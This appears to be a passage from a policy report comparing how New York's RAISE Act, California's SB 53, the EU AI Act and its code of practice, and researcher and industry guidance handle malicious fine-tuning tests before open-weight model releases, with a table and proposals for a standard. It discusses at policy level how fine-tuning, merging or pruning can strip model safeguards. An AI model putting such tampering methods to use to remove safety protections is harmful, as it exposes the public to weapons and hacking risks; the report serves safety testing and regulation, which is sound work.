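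New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. Those amendments appear to have removed both provisions. The testing provision would have made it hard for a developer to ignore hostile fine-tuning altogether, though it did not set a method or a budget.

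The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer models in Europe. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

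gpt-oss probably fell below this threshold too, since training rarely runs at more than half of a processor's top speed. Nemotron 3 Ultra is close enough that its later training could have taken it over. Ergo would reach 10^25 after about 30 trillion tokens, so Amazon may well have to comply if it offers the model in Europe.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed it. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it. Under the code's safety chapter, testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and developers must take their release plans into account.

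A developer that plans to publish its weights would struggle to comply with the code without something like a malicious fine-tuning test, though the code doesn't name one as a requirement. A realistic attacker can retrain published weights, so a test that uses only prompts would not match what the attacker can do. A developer could still argue that realistic attackers have little money or skill, and run a weak test on that basis.

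Under the code, a developer doesn't have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. It can also skip some outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed. *Beyond the Binary* adds that, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

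As a rough criterion, the Commission's guidelines also treat a company that retrains someone else's model as the developer of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that threshold is about 700,000 processor-hours, or $1.4 million at two dollars an hour. A biology start-up could therefore retrain the model extensively without taking on a developer's duties.

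### Recommendations from researchers and industry

Casper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, say more directly than any of the official texts that they consider tests of tampered models necessary for assessing the real risks of an open release. They surveyed the most downloaded language models from ten organisations, all released in 2025, and found that only gpt-oss came with such a test. Six came with at least a brief account of how the developer had selected training data for safety, and none had a staged release. The survey stopped in October 2025, before Inkling's release, and the researchers stress that developers may have done work they didn't report.

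Laws and official guidance don't offer a finished procedure, because researchers still disagree about what a tampering test should include. Most tests use fine-tuning, but an attacker can also merge the model with another, remove some of its parameters or compress it, and a safeguard that survives one of these changes can fail under another. Testing every combination would take too many resources. If a standard named only a few attacks, developers could build safeguards that withstood those attacks but few others.

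*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It is dated 30 July 2025, just before OpenAI released gpt-oss, so it couldn't take malicious fine-tuning into account. Its finding still holds because later texts have not produced a common standard.

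The Frontier Model Forum, which includes Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could write a standard without waiting for a government. Its guidance on outside assessment separates a review of a developer's methods from an independent test, which is a useful distinction for any standard. The Forum doesn't appear to have required hostile fine-tuning tests before developers publish weights, and it has no legal power to do so.

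### What a usable standard would have to fix

A developer could fine-tune a model for an afternoon and claim to have run a worst-case test, so a standard would have to specify at least the attacker's budget, the fields to test, the thresholds, the outside review and what to publish. The table shows how much of this each set of rules or guidelines specifies.

| Rules or guidelines | Attacker's budget | Fields | Thresholds | Outside review | Publication |
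|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Unknown | Hacking | Classified | Government, voluntary | None so far |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute draft | Allow for better-resourced attackers, no figure | Weapons and hacking, among others | Developer decides | Suggested | Regular reports suggested |
| California's SB 53 | Not addressed | Weapons, autonomous crime including cyberattacks, loss of control | Developer decides | Developer must describe its approach | Summary by the time of release |
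| EU Act and code | Match realistic attackers, no figure | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Developer decides, with a safety margin | Required, with exceptions | Summary where needed |

New York's amended law largely matches California's. The Action Plan, Casper and colleagues, and *Beyond the Binary* settle none of the five points.

The largest gap in the laws and guidance is the attacker's budget. A dollar figure alone would not be enough, because Wei and colleagues substantially improved a hacking agent with about $16 of computing. A standard would also need to specify the attacker's skill, data and tools, and someone would have to update these as training methods improve. It should require evidence that the fine-tuning worked, such as refusal rates and general test scores from before and after it.

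Which fields to cover is the easiest point to settle, since most of the laws and guidance already include both weapons and hacking. But a law can list biological weapons as a risk without requiring anyone to train a model in biology. A standard would have to state which fields need that training and when a helpful-only test is enough, perhaps for small developers whose models are clearly weaker than ones already tested.

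The official texts either leave the threshold to the developer or keep it secret. Secrecy is partly justified for a government hacking benchmark, because developers could train on the tasks if they were published. But unless an independent body knows the threshold before the test, secrecy creates the problem that METR raised about OpenAI. A standard would also have to specify whether the threshold is fixed or changes as rivals release stronger models.

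The EU has the firmest rule on outside review. For that review to be useful in an open release, the reviewer would need to see the fine-tuned model's results as well as the experiment plan, and report before the weights are released. California's publication deadline has a similar weakness, because a company can publish its risk summary and its weights at the same time. For open weights, the summary would need to come out some weeks earlier.
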